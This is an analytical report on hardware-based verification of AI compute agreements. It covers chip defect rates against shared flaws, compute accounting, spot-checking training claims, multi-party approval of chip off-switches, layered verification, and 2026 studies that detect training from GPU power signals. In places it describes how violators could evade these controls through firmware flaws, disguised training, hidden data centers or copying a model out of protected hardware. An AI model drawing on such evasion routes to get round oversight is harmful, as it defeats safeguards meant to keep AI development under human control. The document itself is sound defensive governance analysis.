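Rules that take thousands of chips to break, such as a cap on the computation in a training run, can tolerate the failure rates of individual chips, but rules that take only one chip to break, such as a ban on copying a model, probably can't. A flaw that every chip shares could defeat both kinds of rule. It would do the most harm in off-switches, because it could shut down the chips of owners who have done nothing wrong.

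### Scattered defects and shared flaws

Suppose again that a limit fails open independently in 0.5% of chips, a pessimistic figure because most factory defects would not affect the limit. An owner of 10,000 chips would have about 50 without a working limit, whereas a flaw shared by every chip would disable the limit on all 10,000.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, but Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches around half of a chip's peak. At half of peak, 50 H100s would need nearly 13 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and 10,000 would need 23 days.

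The next table shows how likely an owner of 10,000 chips is to have enough uncontrolled ones for a violation, assuming a 1% chance of a shared flaw each year.

| Uncontrolled chips needed | Chance that scattered defects supply them | Chance that a shared flaw supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| 50 | 52% | 1% |
| 100 | Less than one in a billion | 1% |
| 1,000 | Effectively zero | 1% |

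Violations that need up to about 70 uncontrolled chips are more likely to come from scattered defects, and larger ones from a shared flaw. With a million chips, the threshold is about 5,200. It stays close to 0.5% of the fleet at any size, so an owner who needs 10,000 uncontrolled chips would have to own about two million to get them from scattered defects.

The 1% annual figure is an illustration and may be too low. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust features. Most of them might not allow anyone to lift a usage limit. But if the chance of a flaw that did allow it were 10% a year, the chance over five years would be 41%, compared with 5% at 1% a year.

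Splitting a purchase between two chip designs helps only against the largest violations. If half of the 10,000 chips used each design and flaws in the two designs were independent, the chance of losing control of all the chips in a year would fall from 1% to one in 10,000. But the chance of losing control of at least 5,000 would double to about 2%.

If the flaw is confined to one batch, the maker can spread the affected chips among customers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes assigning chips to customers at random, so that nobody who sabotaged a batch could count on buying it. If 1,000 chips in a million were compromised, an owner of 10,000 would receive about ten of them. Random assignment does not help if the flaw is in the design.

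### Accounting for compute across large clusters

Compute accounting compares the computation a data center did with the work its operator declared. A large gap suggests undeclared work. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale violations, which take thousands of chips for several months, so the most important error is failing to notice that many chips.

Random errors in usage meters nearly cancel out in a total across many chips. If each of 10,000 meters is off by a random 10%, their sum will typically be off by only 0.1%. But if a firmware error makes every meter read 10% low, the sum will also be 10% low, which could hide the work of 1,000 chips.

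Inspectors could also measure the chips from outside. They could compare the hours the chips are active with the time the declared work should take, estimate the number of operations from power use, or check that the pattern of power use matches the declared work.

These methods are imprecise because programs use chips with very different efficiency, from below 1% of a chip's peak speed to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. During training, chips also repeat some operations to save memory, so they do more operations than the model requires. The weather may matter too, since Meta saw speed vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day while training Llama 3.

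Measurement error is therefore a bigger problem than defective chips. A 5% margin of error on a 100,000-chip cluster could hide 5,000 chips, while scattered defects would leave about 500 uncontrolled. Baker and colleagues accept that outside measurement suits only agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That share becomes more dangerous as developers learn to train capable models with less computation.

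An inefficient operator could also cause a false alarm. If inspectors assume that software reaches 50% of peak speed and an honest company reaches only 40%, its declared work will account for only 80% of its chip-hours. Lowering the assumption to 40% would clear the company, but a company that reaches 50% could then hide a fifth of its computing. Baker and colleagues suggest helping inefficient companies improve their software, which would narrow the efficiency gap between companies.

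Outside meters provide real redundancy because they can come from different suppliers than the chips. Precise accounting might need one meter per chip, which would mean millions in total. One meter per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Neither arrangement would reveal chips in an undeclared building. Inspectors would have to find those through sales records, location checks or intelligence.

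### Claims about a training run or a deployed model

A developer might claim that it trained a model with certain data, or that the model it offers customers is the one that passed a safety test. To help check such claims, the chips could sign a record of the work. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of the work on computers they trust and compare the results.

Suppose inspectors divide a training run into 10,000 segments and repeat 100 of them, chosen at random. They would have about a one in 38,000 chance of missing a lie about 10% of the run, but a 99% chance of missing a lie about a single segment. The method can therefore support claims about most of a run, but not a claim that the developer never used a banned dataset. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction, because a developer could break a rule covering all of the training data with a small amount of computing.

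Defective chips can make an honest developer's results look false. Baker and colleagues call hardware errors very rare, citing studies that found up to about 30 temporary memory errors per billion hours. But the median defective accelerator at Google produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours. If ten of 10,000 chips had that error rate, they would produce about 20 wrong outputs in a 90-day run. Inspectors who repeated 1% of the run would have about an 18% chance of encountering at least one.

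Inspectors could allow for occasional errors by ignoring one or two mismatches. In the example of a developer who lied about 10% of the run, requiring at least three mismatches would still catch the lie 99.8% of the time. Inspectors would also have to allow for rounding differences, since chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. For deployed models, Baker and colleagues think inspectors could get exact matches by using whole-number arithmetic and controlling the other sources of variation.

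False alarms are harmful because investigating them can expose secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and in serious cases demand direct access to code or a temporary shutdown. If a faulty multiplier forced a developer to show its code, the disclosure could not be undone.

How many compromised chips a violation takes depends on the rule being broken. According to Aarne and Petrie, secretly training a large model would take many, while breaking rules on fine-tuning or deployment could take only a few. Copying a powerful model out of the protected system might take just one. A rule that depends on every chip working can't tolerate any failures, and at a failure rate of 0.5%, an owner of 1,000 chips would have a 99% chance of having at least one uncontrolled chip, though not every such chip would let the owner copy a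 model.

Repeating the work on separate computers is the main form of redundancy. It is weaker if those computers use the same type of chip, because a backdoor could produce the same false result on both. Baker and colleagues propose converting the developer's code to run on different hardware, which would expose many of these backdoors but take extra work. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-center computation but could after five years of serious effort. States would need special verification hardware in data centers, plus a separate data center, checked by all sides, where tests could run without revealing secrets.

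### Licenses and off-switches

For licenses and off-switches, wrongful lockouts matter more than missed violations. Fifty faulty chips among 10,000 would matter little, whether they ran without a license or refused to run. But an error that made every chip reject valid licenses would stop all 10,000. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use, that shutdown would cost $480,000 a day. Shutting down a million chips would cost $48 million a day and harm everyone who relied on the services they ran.

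Somebody might also shut down the chips on purpose. Aarne and Petrie consider a treaty under which chips need new firmware every few months and all the main states must approve each version. Any one of those states could stop everyone's chips by refusing approval. A state that had secretly removed this requirement from its own chips would have the most to gain, because its rivals would lose their computing power while it kept its own.

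#### Who should approve a shutdown?

Several proposals would require more than one party to agree to a shutdown. In the version Aarne and Petrie describe, a license from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree to turn it off. This protects owners, but it also lets one state keep a violator's chips running.

The table shows the trade-off for five states, assuming that they act independently and that each has a 2% chance a year of wrongly refusing a license and a 2% chance of wrongly granting one.

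| Signatures needed to keep running | Yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown | Yearly chance that a violator keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 3 in a billion | About 10% |
| Three of five | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| All five | About 10% | 3 in a billion |

Real states would not act independently. If the five belonged to two blocs whose members always voted together, the chance of a wrongful shutdown under the one-signature rule would rise from three in a billion to one in 2,500. That is still low, but adding allies of existing signers to the list provides little extra protection.

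Aarne and Petrie suggest a separate rule for firmware, so that a disagreement doesn't stop every chip. All states would have to approve a change, but fewer signatures could extend the life of the current version. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then quietly extend the old ones for its own chips. If a majority had to sign and there were only three states, two of them could coerce the third by refusing to extend the firmware on its chips.

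Approval by several parties would not help if the fault were in the chip's own license check. As a fallback, Aarne and Petrie propose always letting chips run small jobs and approved programs, such as a model that authorities had already judged safe. They expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions. Baker and colleagues mention a milder design in which the owner's chips issue the licenses and the regulator only monitors. The regulator could then not shut anyone down, even a violator.

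Redundant hardware can make lockouts more common. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply a security processor, and that the chip lock itself if the two disagree. Each bloc would need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure around the part that compares the two. But a fault in either processor could lock the chip. If 0.5% of each type were faulty, about 100 chips in 10,000 would lock, instead of 50 with a single processor.

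#### Reporting or enforcing?

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which chips only report on compliance may be more stable than one in which chips enforce it, largely because many chips can have the same flaw. If one side found a firmware flaw that unlocked all its chips at once, an enforcement system would keep its rival's chips locked. Under a reporting agreement, the rival could drop its own restraint as soon as it detected the violation.

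They illustrate this with a simple model of two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. A race also has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe, which is worth nothing to both. Breaking the agreement pays only if

1.5 × 0.9 × (chance of winning) > 1,

which means a chance of winning above 74%. If the other bloc can respond quickly, the chance stays near 50%. A flaw that freed only one side's chips might raise it above 74%.

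The result depends heavily on how much each bloc values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold drops to 56%, so even a small lead could make cheating worthwhile. Losing the race is also no better than a catastrophe in the model. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic and makes the agreement look more stable than it would be.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose combining six "largely independent" layers of verification. They argue that each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The table adds weaknesses that several layers could share.

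| Layer | How it works | What it might share with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Chips sign records of their own work | Root of trust, keys and chip supplier |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Keys for reading encrypted data, device supplier |
| Analog sensors | Separate devices measure signals such as power use | Device supplier, reference chips for comparison |
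| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | A small, loyal group that keeps the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | The same group |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | The same group, and secrecy measures around it |

The technical layers are independent only if their designers avoid shared keys, parts and reference data. A network tap can't read encrypted traffic without the key. If that key came from the chip's own root of trust, one compromise could defeat both the chip's records and the tap. Taps and sensors that used the same security chip could also fail together. Even a sensor from a separate supplier might depend on the chipmaker if inspectors used that company's chips to learn what normal power use looks like.

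Suppose each layer misses one violation in five. If the six layers were independent, they would all miss about one violation in 15,600. But suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw defeats all three technical layers, and a 5% chance that a well-guarded group defeats all three human ones. All six would then miss about one violation in 300, which is still far fewer than the one in five a single layer would miss.

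The layers also need to cover every route to a violation. Inspectors must check that declared work is described accurately and follows the rules, that known data centers do nothing undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centers. If they detect 99% of false declarations but only 60% of hidden data centers, a violator would build a hidden one.

The human layers make it harder to defeat the technical ones. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Large AI projects also have many potential witnesses, with 529 contributors listed for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the work. They also expect violators could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, so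 the six layers are still a plan.

### Recognizing training from physical signals

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether software can infer what a GPU is doing from physical signals. This would be useful for compute accounting because training normally uses power differently from running a finished model, and software can detect the difference without seeing the model or its data.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that GPUs already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead measures current with a probe clamped around a GPU's power cables.

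| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | GPU's own sensors and counters | External probe |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs | 930 recordings of five seconds |
| Categories | Training or not training | Training, running a model, or non-AI work |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |

Gargiulo and Kulp tested their software on AI models it had not encountered. It scored 0.955 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false identifications and weights the three categories equally. Both studies found some deliberately disguised training harder to recognize.

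Rahman and Tajdari's method relies on the chip's root of trust, because otherwise an owner who controls the software could report false readings. They say a reliable version would need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and secure boot, so a flaw in the root of trust could defeat both their method and attestation. The external probe does not rely on the root of trust, but it has worked on only one GPU, and a regulator would need physical access to the data center and some way to protect the probe from tampering.

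Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly identified other work as training in 3.06% of cases. If 10,000 GPUs were doing no training, it would flag about 306 of them. If errors were independent, this error rate would be acceptable for monitoring large clusters, because secret training on 1,000 of the GPUs would raise the number flagged to roughly 1,250. The rate would be far too high for a system that switched off individual chips.

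The errors would probably not be independent, because a data center often runs the same program on thousands of GPUs. If the software misclassified a program running on 10,000 GPUs as training, it could flag all of them at once, and checking again an hour later would give the same wrong result. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as the results of rerunning part of the work, before they accused the operator.

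Baker and colleagues treat this kind of identification as a supplement because it reveals too little to verify most rules. It could support a ban on training at certain data centers, but it could not show which model a company trained, what data the company used or whether the model passed a safety test.
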